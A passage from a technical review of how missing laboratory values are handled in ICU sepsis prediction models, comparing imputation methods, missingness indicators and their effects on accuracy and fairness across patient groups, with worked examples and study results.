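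The assumption that an unmeasured value is normal is weakest for an undertested group. If 100 patients in each of two groups have failing kidneys, and clinicians measure creatinine in 90 of them in group A and 70 in group B, filling in normal values assigns a normal creatinine to 10 sick patients in group A and 30 in group B. A labelling program that scores missing SOFA components as 0 makes the same mistake for these patients. The model then learns to associate a normal creatinine with no sepsis, and test data labelled the same way appear to confirm it.

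#### Population and group means

Filling gaps with the mean is safe if values are missing completely at random (MCAR). But ICU clinicians test patients they are worried about more often, so the mean probably makes a healthy untested patient look somewhat ill. It also weakens relationships between variables, because a patient in shock and a patient about to go home get the same filled-in lactate.

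Replacing a missing value with the mean for the patient's group allows for real differences between groups. This method is suitable when a group has fewer tests because of poor access to care, and the patients who are tested are a random sample of the group. It requires knowing each patient's group, both in the training data and at the bedside.

#### Forward fill

Forward fill needs an earlier result. Before a patient's first test, Siddappa and colleagues used the average among the training patients, so their version of forward fill is mean imputation for any patient who never had the test.

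The accuracy of forward fill also depends on how often clinicians repeat a test. Two patients might each have a lactate of 1.2 at hour 2 that starts to climb at hour 14. If clinicians retest one at hour 16 and the other at hour 26, forward fill gives the model the outdated normal value for ten hours longer in the second patient. When a patient is recovering, forward fill instead keeps an abnormal value after the true one has improved. Both errors will be more common in groups that clinicians retest less often.

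#### Multiple imputation

Multiple imputation by chained equations (MICE) estimates each missing value from the patient's other data:

1. Fill every gap with a starting value, such as the median.
2. Fit a regression that predicts lactate from all the other variables, using the patients who have a lactate result.
3. Replace the filled-in lactates with random draws from the regression's predictions.
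4. Do the same for bilirubin, creatinine and every other incomplete variable, then repeat the whole cycle, often ten times.
5. Run the procedure several times to get several completed datasets, train a model on each, and average the models' predictions.

The draws vary more when the other data are less informative about lactate, so the prediction reflects some of the uncertainty. But the regression in step 2 is fitted only to tested patients. Its estimates are sound if values are missing at random (MAR), and can be badly wrong if clinicians choose whom to test based on signs that aren't charted. Statisticians often recommend adding more variables to the regressions to make MAR more plausible. One option is the patient's group, and Jeanselme and colleagues call the version that includes it Group MICE.

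#### Neural imputers

Neural imputers replace the regressions with a neural network. A denoising autoencoder adds random noise to a patient's recorded values and learns to recover the originals. A masked autoencoder hides some of the recorded values and learns to predict them. GRU-D starts from the last measurement and moves it towards the average as time passes, a compromise between forward fill and mean imputation.

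Researchers can train and score neural imputers only on measured values. A network may predict lactate values hidden for testing very accurately in patients who had the test and still be wrong about patients who did not. Siddappa and colleagues note that Poette and colleagues ranked the neural imputer SAITS among the most accurate at reconstructing values in a 2026 benchmark on MIMIC-IV. In Siddappa and colleagues' own sepsis models, SAITS did no better than filling in the population mean.

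Some neural imputers could also leak information from the future. BRITS reads a patient's series both forwards and backwards, so on a finished record it can use a lactate from hour 30 to fill the gap at hour 20, when clinicians would not yet have that result. Siddappa and colleagues avoided the leak by filling each hour separately, but this meant giving up the patterns over time that BRITS and SAITS were designed to use.

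### Group mean or population mean?

Jeanselme and colleagues showed that filling in missing values with a group's own mean can harm the group it is meant to help. This can happen even though the method seems fairer than using the overall mean, particularly if the group is a small minority whose results hardly affect it.

The reason is that untested patients may differ from tested ones, by an amount that depends on how closely testing follows the true value. For any group,

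mean of untested = mean of tested − ρσ / √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of the group that clinicians test, σ is the standard deviation of the true values in the whole group, and ρ is the correlation between being tested and the true value. If clinicians test at random, ρ is 0 and the group mean is exactly right. If they pick out the patients with high lactate, ρ is positive and the untested patients have lower values. Calculating ρ would require the lactate of the untested patients, which is the missing information.

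In the example, group B's tested patients average 3.0 and the overall average is 2.0. Each method's squared bias is the squared difference between the value it fills in and the true average of the untested patients.

| True average of group B's untested patients | Squared bias of the group mean (3.0) | Squared bias of the population mean (2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.56 | 0.36 |
| 3.2 | 0.04 | 1.44 |

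The two rows correspond to the same dataset. If clinicians test 40% of group B and the standard deviation of lactate is 2, an average lactate of 1.4 among untested patients implies a correlation of 0.39 between lactate and being tested, and an average of 3.2 implies a correlation of −0.05. The two methods are equally good when the untested average is 2.5, which implies a correlation of 0.12. The group mean is therefore better when the correlation is below about 0.12, including whenever clinicians tend to test the group B patients with lower lactate.

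A strong positive correlation is plausible when clinicians wait until group B's patients look very ill before ordering the test. This habit also raises the group's observed mean, so filling in missing values with the group mean seems most necessary when it is least accurate. A negative correlation is less intuitive but possible, for example if group B's sickest patients are concentrated in a hospital that can rarely measure lactate.

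The harm also depends on the direction of the error. Overestimating lactate makes group B's healthy patients look sick, and if staff can respond to only a fixed number of alerts, alerts for these patients use up responses that septic patients need. The model misses more of group B's septic patients when their lactate is underestimated, because they look healthy.

The error from filling in missing values with a constant comes partly from squared bias and partly from the spread of the true values around their average. No constant can remove the second part. *Fairness without Imputation* (2021) analyses this case, in which the model builder knows nothing else about the patient and a constant is the best available guess. The same constant can be less accurate for one group because that group's values are missing in a different pattern or vary more. The paper also proves that no imputation method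 ensures fairness for every prediction task, so a method that worked well for predicting mortality would need to be checked again before use in a sepsis model.

The algorithm affects how much a biased input harms the predictions. A population mean such as 2.037 rarely matches a real lactate result, since laboratories usually report one decimal place. A tree-based model can therefore learn to treat that number as a sign that nobody did the test. Logistic regression has only one slope for lactate, so it has to treat 2.037 as a real result. If the builder fills gaps with group means, the filled-in number also reveals the patient's group, even if race was left out of the inputs.

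### Simulated patients

Jeanselme and colleagues tested imputation methods on simulated data, where they could control why values were missing. Each simulation had 10,100 patients, of whom 100 belonged to a marginalised group in which the disease had a different pattern. Of the two features, the first was always present, and the researchers deleted some values of the second to imitate one of their three mechanisms: limited access to care, a guideline that fits one group badly, or confirmation bias.

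Researchers filled in the missing values with different methods, trained a logistic regression after each, and averaged the results of 100 simulations. Under limited access, all the methods had similar AUROCs overall, but the marginalised group's AUROC differed by about 0.1 between MICE and Group MICE. Group MICE had the smaller performance gap.

With the badly fitting guideline, Group MICE instead did worse than MICE for the marginalised group. The researchers suggest that an extra variable can add noise. That seems likely here, since the method has at most 100 patients, some with missing values, from which to learn how the group differs. Under confirmation bias, the two methods did not clearly differ in fairness.

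The researchers also tried adding missingness indicators (inputs that record whether a test was done) to Group MICE. The indicators helped under confirmation bias, where the absence of a test is informative, and hurt under limited access.

These simulations are good evidence that the best method depends on why the values are missing, but the size of the differences between methods means little for an ICU. Each test set included only about 20 patients from the marginalised group, so the researchers needed 100 repetitions to get a stable average. A hospital with a single dataset that small could easily see a difference of 0.1 by chance.

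### Predicting deaths in MIMIC-III

The same researchers then used real records from 36,296 adults in MIMIC-III who survived at least 24 hours after ICU admission. The models used the latest results of 67 laboratory tests from the first day to predict death in the following seven days. The researchers chose death because errors in recording it are less likely to differ between groups. This makes the study a cleaner test of imputation than a sepsis study would be, but it doesn't show how the results carry over to sepsis.

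| Patients | Average number of test orders on the first day | Average number of different tests, out of 67 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 5.24 | 40.9 |
| Not Black | 5.86 | 40.5 |
| Women | 5.54 | 40.8 |
| Men | 6.03 | 40.4 |
| Public insurance | 5.67 | 40.5 |
| Private insurance | 6.11 | 40.8 |
| Died by day 8 | 7.57 | 37.2 |
| Survived to day 8 | 5.68 | 40.8 |

Black patients had 11% fewer lab orders than other patients but about the same variety of tests, so checking only which values were missing would have shown almost no difference between the groups. The groups differed in how old their values were, because a patient with fewer orders is more likely than others to have a latest creatinine from the morning instead of the evening. The researchers did not adjust these counts for how sick patients were, so the counts can't show whether Black patients were undertested.

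Although a typical patient in each demographic group was missing about 26 of the 67 results, the imputation method made little difference to overall performance. The AUROC was 0.748 with median imputation, 0.742 with MICE and 0.738 with Group MICE, each with a standard deviation of about 0.01, so most model builders would treat the three methods as equivalent.

The researchers then supposed that a hospital could give extra care to the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk. A false negative was a patient who died without being in that 30%. Compared with MICE in an otherwise identical pipeline, Group MICE halved the priority given to Black patients and doubled the gap in false negative rates, in favour of patients who were not Black.

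Adding missingness indicators to Group MICE raised the AUROC to 0.786, a far larger gain than any change of imputation method produced. However, the limited-access simulation showed that a higher overall AUROC doesn't guarantee an improvement for every group.

Results also depended on how patients were grouped. Group MICE had the smallest false negative gap between women and men but the largest gaps by ethnicity and insurance. Women were more likely than men to be in the prioritised 30% under every method, yet the models missed a larger share of the women who died. A builder who checked only one of these groupings, or only how many patients in each group were prioritised, could choose a method that looked fair but was worse for some patients.

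The exact size of the gaps is uncertain. The test set had about 3,600 patients, and the false negative rate for Black patients is based only on those who died within the week, who were probably few. The researchers resampled the test set 100 times to measure the uncertainty, but that does not show how much the results would change if they retrained the models on different patients.

### Ten strategies for sepsis prediction

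The most direct evidence on sepsis comes from the October 2026 study by Siddappa and colleagues, who used the Challenge data to compare nine imputation methods and a version of XGBoost that handles missing values itself. Eight of the methods, which the researchers call reconstruction methods, estimate a missing value from typical values or from the patient's other data. These range from the population mean to SAITS. The ninth method is forward fill. The steps after imputation, including the XGBoost settings, were the same for all of them.

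The eight reconstruction methods had patient-level AUROCs between 0.786 and 0.804, and the difference in AUROC was not statistically significant for 22 of the 28 pairs of methods. The researchers then compared which patients each model would flag at an alert rate of 10%. They measured the overlap between two models' lists of flagged patients with the Jaccard index, the number of patients on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten patients that share seven have an index of 7/13, or 0.54.

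Overlap ranged from 0.518 to 0.750 among the 22 model pairs. It was lowest between BRITS and the masked autoencoder, whose AUROCs differed by only 0.010. These two models agreed on about 827 of the 1,211 patients on each list, and each flagged about 384 whom the other did not. Overlap was lower when staff could respond to fewer alerts. Two models can have the same AUROC while ordering the patients without sepsis quite differently, and about seven in ten patients on each list did not have sepsis.

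For the same reason, most of the disagreement was about false alarms, but some of it affected septic patients. With forward fill, the model caught 111 septic patients whom it missed with MIDA, a method that averages several runs of a denoising autoencoder, and with MIDA it caught 74 whom it missed with forward fill. For 185 of the 880 septic patients, or 21%, whether the model flagged them therefore depended on which of the two methods was used.

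Some disagreement between lists would probably occur even without any real difference between methods. MIDA and the plain denoising autoencoder are nearly the same method, yet their lists had an overlap of only 0.750. Tiny changes in score can move patients near the cut-off on or off a list. The study used a single random seed, so it didn't measure how much the lists from two runs of the same method would differ. A builder should measure this before attributing changes in an alert list to imputation.

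The neural imputers gave no advantage over filling in the population mean, which was also the fastest method. The whole pipeline took 37 seconds with the population mean, compared with 7.5 minutes with SAITS. This result applies only to models that use one hour of data at a time. The sequential imputers might do better if they could use a patient's whole history so far.

### Why forward fill scored higher

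Forward fill had the highest AUROC, 0.816, which was significantly higher than that of every reconstruction method except the population mean (0.804). Its alert list also differed most from the others. The overlap with each was 0.40 to 0.45, so about four in ten of the patients it flagged would not be on any given method's list.

Siddappa and colleagues suggest that forward fill benefits from the way clinicians order tests. If clinicians test when they suspect that a patient is getting worse, the last result tends to be more abnormal than the average. Forward fill carries that result forward, while the other methods fill the gap with a value closer to normal. The researchers did not test this explanation.

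A simpler reason may be at least as important. Their XGBoost model reads one hour of data at a time, and forward fill is the only one of the nine methods that keeps a result available in later hours. If a nurse draws blood at 6 a.m. and the creatinine is 2.5, forward fill carries that value into the 7 a.m. row, while mean imputation goes back to the average.

The hospital ward study by Sun and colleagues fits this explanation. They used 12 laboratory tests from 105,198 admissions to Duke University Hospital between 2014 and 2016 to predict which patients on general wards would die or need intensive care within 12 hours. Forward fill generally helped the two kinds of model that used one 12-hour block at a time, and both performed best when it was combined with normal values for tests that had no earlier result. It did not help a recurrent neural network, which processes the blocks in order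 and so can retain information from earlier ones, and in one combination it made the network significantly worse.

In the same study, the method closest to MICE had the lowest AUROC with all three kinds of model. The methods that did best with the recurrent network marked which values were missing in its input. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) also found that missingness indicators generally outperformed imputation, in this case for bloodstream infections caused by central venous catheters. Neither study predicted sepsis.

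#### Late alerts and stale values

Forward fill's extra detections came later than those it shared with other methods. Among septic patients flagged by both forward fill and another method, predicted risk first crossed the alert threshold a median of 22 to 26 hours before the first hour labelled as sepsis. For the 111 patients whom forward fill caught and MIDA missed, the median lead was 5 hours, and in 48 of them the alert came no earlier than the label. MIDA's own extra detections had a median lead of 2.5 hours.

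"Late" is relative here, because the Challenge organisers had already moved the labels six hours earlier. An alert five hours before the first labelled hour would come about 11 hours before the recorded onset of sepsis, which could still be useful to staff. An alert after the label starts may leave them very little time.

Some of these detections may be accidental. Suppose a patient has a lactate of 4.0 on arrival, improves quickly, and has no further lactate test. Forward fill keeps the 4.0 in every row, so the predicted risk stays high for days. If the patient develops sepsis on day 4 from an infected catheter, the model counts as having predicted it, though the old lactate was unrelated to the new infection. In the Challenge data, a quarter of the gaps between laboratory measurements lasted 11 hours or more.

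The researchers scored each patient by the highest risk at any hour of the stay, which makes such accidents more likely because a patient who stays for a week has more chances to cross the threshold than one who stays for a day. Septic patients flagged only by forward fill had a median stay of 55 hours, compared with 43 hours for those flagged only by MIDA. When the researchers scored patients on only the first 24 hours, the difference in length of stay largely disappeared, but forward fill still flagged a different set of patients from the other methods.

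Siddappa and colleagues conclude that they can't tell from their comparison whether forward fill is more sensitive or just repeats old abnormal values. A model builder can investigate by limiting how long a value carries forward, for example to 24 hours, and checking whether the extra septic patients are still flagged. If most of them are no longer flagged, the model was relying on old results. The right limit varies by test, since lactate can change within an hour or two and bilirubin usually takes much longer.

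### Imputation and group gaps in sepsis prediction

No published study appears to have measured how the choice of imputation method changes performance gaps between demographic groups in sepsis prediction itself. Siddappa and colleagues suggest comparing alert lists within demographic groups as a fairness check but did not do so.

Results for each hospital system give a rough idea of how a performance gap between patient groups can change with the method of handling missing values. Every method had a higher AUROC for patients at Emory than for those at Beth Israel Deaconess. The gap was 0.017 with MIDA and with XGBoost's own handling of missing values, 0.029 with forward fill and 0.030 with BRITS. The test set had only 531 septic patients from Beth Israel Deaconess and 349 from Emory, so differences this small may be due to chance.

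The closest parallel with results by race is a study of cancer screening. *Real world deployment of a pancreatic cancer risk model* (January 2026) compares three imputation methods, abbreviated SME, IFCE and SMI. The table shows how many cancers the model would have found in each group by screening the 1% of patients with the highest predicted risk.

| Method | White (115 cancers) | Black (36) | Hispanic (79) | Asian or Pacific Islander (21) |
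|---|---|---|---|---|
| SME | 28 | 9 | 13 | 7 |
| IFCE | 25 | 6 | 17 | 6 |
| SMI | 15 | 5 | 12 | 3 |

SME and IFCE found almost the same number of cancers (57 and 54), but IFCE found four more than SME in Hispanic patients and three fewer in Black patients. With SME, sensitivity was about equal for Black and White patients (25% and 24%), but with IFCE it was 17% for Black patients and 22% for White patients. Three patients account for the change among Black patients, so this is weak evidence about which method is fairer. Calibration was worst for Black patients, and SMI, which found the fewest cancers, did best of the three on that measure.

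*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) describes a way to audit whether models disagree more about patients in some groups than in others. Its models predict death in hospital and were trained on 39,046 MIMIC-IV admissions and externally validated on eICU. A similar audit could compare sepsis models that differ only in how they fill in missing laboratory values.

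### Choosing a method

The hospital's software has to fill gaps the same way the training code did. *Fairness without Imputation* lists a mismatch between training and use as one way imputation can make a model unfair. If a builder fills missing lactates with a mean of 2.0 in training and the hospital's software fills them with 1.35, the model will treat every untested patient as if a test had found a reassuringly low lactate. The group with the most missing values will then have the most patients whose risk is understated. Sun and colleagues point out that imputation models are usually separate from the prediction model, so a hospital using MICE or a neural imputer has to install and maintain a second model.

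The builder can then train the sepsis model with several methods and compare sensitivity in each group at the same alert rate. For a model that reads one hour at a time, forward fill and the population mean are sensible starting points because both take little compute and did well on the Challenge data. Normal-value imputation and MICE are worth adding because they make different assumptions about the untested patients. If one method has a clearly smaller performance gap, the builder should check that the gap is smaller because the model catches more septic patients in the worse-off group, not because it misses more in the other.

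Comparing methods tests only the assumptions built into those methods, so varying the assumption directly is a more systematic check. In the lactate example, the builder could fill in group B's missing values with 1.4, then 1.8, and so on up to 3.2, training a new model each time. If the performance gap barely changes, the unknown average does not matter much for this model. If the performance gap is small at 1.4 and large at 3.2, the builder needs to find out which value is closer to the truth.

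We can't determine that from the records, but a small amount of new data might be enough. With ethical approval, a hospital could add a lactate test to the next routine blood draw for a random sample of patients whose clinicians had not ordered one. If lactate in group B has a standard deviation of 2, testing 100 such patients from that group would estimate their average to within about 0.4, enough to distinguish 1.4 from 3.2.

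## Using the absence of a test as a predictor

Imputation can hide that a test was never done. Model builders can keep this information by adding predictors that record which tests clinicians ordered, how recently and how often. These predict illness well because clinicians test the patients they worry about. This reliance on clinicians' concern is a drawback in a sepsis model, since a warning is most valuable for patients whom clinicians do not yet suspect of having sepsis.

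### Ways to represent the testing pattern

The simplest way to use the absence of a test as a predictor is to add a missingness indicator for each test, a column that is 1 in hours when staff ran the test and 0 otherwise. Model builders often add the hours since the last test and the number of tests so far. The table shows these columns for the patient in the imputation example, whose only lactate result in the first 20 hours was 4.0 mmol/L at hour 3. The lactate value is the training patients' average before the first test and is forward-filled after it.

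| Hour | Lactate value | Measured this hour | Hours since last test | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 0 | None yet | 0 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 0 | 17 | 1 |

The lactate value is the same at hours 3 and 20, and only the other columns show that the later one is 17 hours old. These columns are worth adding because they let the model give less weight to an old result. But they also show that no clinician has ordered a second test in those 17 hours, and the model will use that too.

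Tests that are usually ordered together can share one missingness indicator. Sharafoddini and colleagues found seven groups of tests in MIMIC-III whose indicators had correlations of at least 0.95, because clinicians order those tests together. One group included bilirubin and three liver enzymes, and another included creatinine and urea nitrogen. Using one indicator per group keeps nearly all of the information and prevents a logistic regression from dividing the weight arbitrarily among nearly identical columns.

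In their Duke University Hospital study, Sun and colleagues tried two ways of representing missing values without imputing them. Categorical encoding labels each test "low", "normal", "high" or "unknown", so even a simple model can give "unknown" its own weight. With a missingness embedding, a neural network learns a short list of numbers for each test that represents a missing value. Either way, the hospital doesn't need to install a second model to fill in missing values.

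#### GRU-D

GRU-D, a neural network for incomplete time series, comes from Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*. It builds on the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that reads a patient's record step by step and carries a memory from each step to the next. When a test is missing, GRU-D fills in a mixture of the patient's last result and the average:

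value = γ × last result + (1 − γ) × average

γ = exp(−max(0, w × δ + b))

δ is the time since the last test, and w and b are numbers the network learns for each test. Suppose it learns w = 0.1 per hour and b = 0 for lactate. A result of 4.0 then becomes 3.8 after one hour and 2.4 after 17 hours, moving towards the average of 2.0. GRU-D's memory fades in a similar way as gaps grow longer, and the model also takes the missingness indicators as inputs.

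In a GRU-D model trained on ICU data from the 2012 PhysioNet Challenge, Che and colleagues found that γ barely changed with time for most of the 33 variables. Arterial pH and temperature were among the few exceptions. Much of the method's advantage may therefore come from the indicators and the fading memory rather than the drift towards the average.

#### Decision trees

Tree-based methods such as XGBoost can use the testing pattern even if the developer never adds an indicator for missing values. Suppose XGBoost is evaluating a split at a lactate of 2.5. In the training data, sepsis develops in 30 of the 100 patients above 2.5, 16 of the 200 below it, and 14 of the 700 with no lactate result. XGBoost tries sending all 700 untested patients down each branch and keeps the option with the smaller error. Here it sends them down the low-lactate branch, because their 2% risk is closer to that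 branch's 8% than to the other's 30%.

The tree now sends untested patients down the same branch as patients with reassuring results, much as it would if their missing values were filled in with normal ones. If clinicians undertest a group, that group's untested septic patients go down this branch too.

Some developers get a similar effect by replacing missing values with a number that no test could return. Prasad and colleagues describe an emergency department sepsis model, developed by Delahanty and colleagues, that used −9,999 because it performed better than other approaches. A decision tree can then separate patients with a missing value from the rest with a single split at zero.

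Some models used outside research also handle missing values natively. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, published in 2026, evaluated a vendor's model that scored every adult in a US health system every 15 minutes. The system recorded missing oxygen delivery as room air, but the model processed all other missing inputs without imputation. An auditor therefore cannot conclude that a model ignores the testing pattern just because it has no indicator columns.

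### How much the pattern adds

*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) is the largest study of how test ordering relates to outcomes. It covers 669,452 patients who had contact with two Boston hospitals in 2005 and 2006. For 233 of 272 laboratory tests, merely having the test was associated with a patient's odds of being alive three years later, usually with lower odds. Patients who had a white blood cell count had 1.45 times the odds of dying, after adjustment for age, sex and race. For 22 tests, many of them typical of routine check-ups, having the test was associated with better survival.

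The researchers then compared how well each test's result and its timing (the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test) predicted survival. Timing was the better predictor for 118 (68%) of the 174 tests where either kind of information helped. For example, 85.4% of patients with a normal white cell count at 4 a.m. survived, compared with 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 p.m. Doctors rarely order blood tests at 4 a.m. unless the patient is in hospital and unwell.

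That effect is probably weaker in an ICU, where everyone is an inpatient and an early-morning blood draw may be routine. The ICU evidence is more modest but still suggests that the absence of a test helps predict outcomes. Sharafoddini and colleagues trained a mortality model on missing-value indicators alone, and it had an AUROC of 0.684. More than 40% of the predictors their selection methods chose were indicators, and the share rose above 60% on the third day. They suggest that nearly all patients get the same tests on the first day, while later orders depend more on how the patient is doing.

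Adding the indicators to the measured values also improved AUROC, but the paper gives inconsistent figures, with a maximum gain of 0.043 in the abstract and an average gain of 0.051 in the results section. Jeanselme and colleagues' mortality study found a similar gain of 0.048. In both studies, the training and test patients came from the same hospital, where ordering habits were the same for both groups.

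The Duke study, which predicted death or transfer to intensive care from general wards, found that patients who deteriorated were tested much more than the others. Of the patients who deteriorated, 40.0% had a lactate test, compared with 14.5% of the others. The figures for arterial oxygen were 70.8% and 15.8%. Even routine tests such as sodium were about 27% more frequent in patients who deteriorated. Some of these tests presumably came in the last hours before the transfer, when clinicians had already noticed the problem.

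Despite large differences in ordering, models that used only the seven selectively ordered tests did not perform significantly better than models that used only the five routine ones.

Che and colleagues' results, although ten years old, show that the way a model receives the pattern of missing values matters. They predicted hospital deaths from the first 48 hours of 19,714 admissions in MIMIC-III. A GRU with mean imputation had an AUROC of 0.819. Adding missingness indicators and the time since the last test raised it to 0.838, and GRU-D reached 0.853. In the 2012 Challenge data, GRU-D was again best at 0.842, but adding the indicators and times did not improve the GRU (0.816, compared with 0.820 for mean imputation). Random forests, which average many decision trees, gained almost nothing from indicators in either dataset.

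They also deleted values from complete recordings of hand gestures, controlling how informative the gaps were. The GRU with the extra columns did well when the gaps were closely related to the correct answer and badly when they were not. Adding indicators for tests with uninformative gaps may therefore only add noise.

### What a test order tells the model

An indicator for whether a test was ordered predicts sepsis mostly because clinicians order tests when they suspect something. The model can therefore score well by repeating a judgement that clinicians have already made. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) describes this kind of problem in its title. Any unevenness in clinicians' judgement also becomes part of the model's predictions.

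Suppose a logistic regression estimates a 5% risk of sepsis for an untested patient with certain vital signs, and its weight for the lactate indicator is 0.9. Logistic regression adds up its inputs in log-odds, and a 5% risk is −2.94 on that scale. If a clinician orders a lactate test, the log-odds rise to −2.04 and the risk rises to 11.5%, before the model takes the result into account.

Suppose that staff receive an alert for any patient whose predicted risk is above 8%, and that two groups of 1,000 patients each all have these vital signs and are equally ill. Clinicians measure lactate in 80% of group A and 60% of group B. If the lactate results themselves change few predictions, the model raises alerts for about 800 patients in group A and 600 in group B. This can happen even if the model's inputs don't include race, sex or language.

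If clinicians order tests partly because of uncharted signs, such as slow capillary refill, the tested patients may be at higher risk, and 11.5% could be the right estimate on average. But the alerts would go to patients whose clinicians were already concerned, while septic patients whom clinicians overlooked would still have an estimated risk of 5%.

The same test order can also indicate a different risk of sepsis in different groups. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 100 with sepsis. In group A, clinicians test 90 of the septic patients and 450 of the others. In group B, they wait for stronger signs and test 70 of the septic patients and 180 of the others. The table shows the true risk in each group and the estimate from a model that uses only whether the patient was tested, assuming its training labels are correct.

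| Patients | True risk, group A | True risk, group B | Model's estimate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 16.7% | 28.0% | 20.3% |
| Untested | 2.2% | 4.0% | 3.3% |

The model underestimates the risk for group B and overestimates it for group A, whether or not the patient had a test. Giving the model each patient's group, and a separate indicator weight for each group, would correct the estimates in this example. It would not help the 30 septic patients in group B whom nobody tested, because the model would still estimate their risk at only 4%.

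If the gap in testing comes from access to care, so that clinicians in group B's hospitals test fewer patients regardless of severity, a missing test is weak evidence about how ill a patient is. The model may still lower its risk estimate when a test is missing if it learned the indicator's weight mainly from group A. This may be why indicators did harm in Jeanselme and colleagues' limited-access simulation.

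### Diagnostic suspicion bias

Prasad and colleagues use the term diagnostic suspicion bias for the error that arises when a model's inputs exist only because a clinician already suspected an illness. In their example of how this could harm a patient, a clinician does not suspect sepsis and orders no lactate test. The model treats the missing result as a sign of health and predicts a low risk, which reassures the clinician, who then waits longer before testing. The patient would be better off without the model.

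They also note that none of the 107 tools in the 2017 review of risk prediction allowed for the possibility that the decision to order a test is informative.

Their own data show how closely testing can track the diagnosis. Among the patients in their training set, who came to the emergency department of Massachusetts General Hospital between 2014 and 2016, 51% of those without sepsis had no lactate result, compared with 1% of those with sepsis. A rule that flagged everyone with a lactate result, whatever the value, would therefore catch 99% of the septic patients and falsely flag 49% of the others, for an AUROC of 0.75. Such a rule could never warn a clinician who had not already ordered the test. (The true association is probably weaker, because the researchers added patients who met the SEP-1 criteria, and SEP-1 prompts clinicians to measure lactate.)

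The clearest evidence on ICU sepsis comes from Singh, Sato and Ohkuma (2021), in *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care*. They trained a GRU on one hospital system in the Challenge data and tested it on the other, with and without a missingness indicator for each of 34 variables. The results on their two tasks went in opposite directions.

| Task | AUROC without indicators | AUROC with indicators |
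|---|---|---|
| Classify a stay as septic or not after reading the whole record | 0.889 | 0.907 |
| Predict sepsis every hour, using only earlier data | 0.766 | 0.757 |

The whole record includes tests that clinicians ordered after they had recognised sepsis. These tests probably explain much of the gain in that task, but they come too late to be useful for early warning. In the hourly task, the model with indicators detected some cases earlier but also raised more false alarms, and its AUROC was slightly lower. The intervals for the two hourly results overlap, so the indicators may have made no real difference, and there is no sign that they helped.

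The gain from the indicators in the whole-record task also varied with age. They raised the AUROC from 0.877 to 0.917 for patients aged 65 to 75, but only from 0.910 to 0.911 for those aged 35 to 45. Singh and colleagues suggest that doctors order relevant tests earlier for older patients because they know that sepsis becomes more common with age.

### Using only routine inputs

One way to avoid diagnostic suspicion bias is to use only information that staff collect for nearly every patient. Prasad and colleagues built a "bland" logistic regression model from nine such variables: age, gender and measures that nurses take on arrival, such as blood pressure, temperature, oxygen saturation and breathing rate. The model uses neither test results nor whether a test was done. On 499 held-out patients, it had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.63 for qSOFA, a bedside score.

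A second model also included an item for major long-term illness and three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient reported fatigue or confusion, whether anyone had recorded a concern about bacterial infection before arrival, and whether the patient had a typical combination of infection symptoms. The AUROC rose to 0.83. Trained reviewers answered the questions from the notes in the study, but busy clinicians facing another pop-up might answer them less carefully.

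The model with the extra questions is less accurate. Delahanty and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.97 for the model that used −9,999, although they tested it on different patients, and part of its advantage may come from the testing pattern itself. At a threshold meant for screening, the model with the extra questions caught an average of 79% of septic patients across four hospitals and falsely flagged 33% of the others. About 4% of the patients whom the researchers picked at random at those hospitals had sepsis, so roughly one alert in eleven would be correct.

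Leaving out laboratory results would hurt an ICU model more than a model used at the emergency department door. Many ICU patients already have useful results when a prediction is made, and some organ failure appears only in those results. If a patient's platelets are falling but blood pressure and breathing are steady, a model without blood tests would rate the patient as healthy. Prasad and colleagues suggest using a restricted model mainly to tell clinicians when to consider a lactate test or a new set of vital signs. A more accurate model could then use the results. In an ICU, this approach would direct extra testing to patients whom clinicians had not thought to test, but no trial in these sources shows that it improves care.

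They audited the model for bias with the three questions, using data from 784 patients at four hospitals from 2016 to 2018. After accounting for the model's score, sepsis was not significantly associated with gender or with being non-White or Hispanic. The model also made no more errors for women or for non-White or Hispanic patients.

This is encouraging but weak evidence of fairness. The audit combined all non-White and Hispanic patients into one group, so it could have missed a problem that affected only Black or only Asian patients. Just over three quarters of the patients at Massachusetts General were White, which leaves few in any other group. The sepsis labels also relied on clinical records, and the researchers acknowledge that the criteria behind them may be biased. Restricting the inputs cannot correct a label that is wrong because nobody did a test, or errors in the routine measurements,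 such as oximeter readings that are too high in Black patients.

### Hospitals with different ordering habits

An indicator's weight reflects the ordering habits in the training data. Suppose a hospital adopts the logistic regression from the example above, but its protocol requires a lactate test for every patient on admission. The indicator is now 1 for everyone and cannot help identify who is ill, yet it still adds 0.9 to every patient's log-odds. A patient whose vital signs imply a 5% risk would get an estimate of 11.5% and an alert. The same would happen if the original hospital introduced such a protocol after installing the model.

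Evidence on how often this happens is mixed. In the study by Singh and colleagues, the indicators improved both whole-record classification and calibration, even though the test patients came from another hospital system. However, both systems are large US academic centres, so their ordering habits may be fairly similar.

According to Singh and colleagues, programs in the 2019 Challenge with more elaborate missingness features lost more performance on the hidden third hospital system than programs with simple indicators or none. The programs differed in many other ways too, so the missingness features may not have been the cause.

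Agniel and colleagues did not try to build a model for hospital use, and warned that one based on their approach might work only at the two hospitals they studied. More recently, *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) cites a study of MIMIC-IV and eICU by Tohyama, which linked features of the testing process to a larger shift between the two databases when predicting sepsis deaths.

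Models that ignore test orders may generalize better. Prasad and colleagues' model with the three questions had an AUROC of 0.83 on the original test set and 0.78 to 0.83 across four hospitals in a later period. Between the two periods, the hospitals changed their record system and SEP-1 came into force, and both changes could have altered how staff ordered and recorded tests.

Another remedy is to retrain the model on local data, as the health system in the 2026 vendor evaluation did with about 250,000 of its own encounters. The model can then learn what a missing test means in that hospital. But if clinicians there test one group less than another, the model will learn that gap too.

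### When to include the testing pattern

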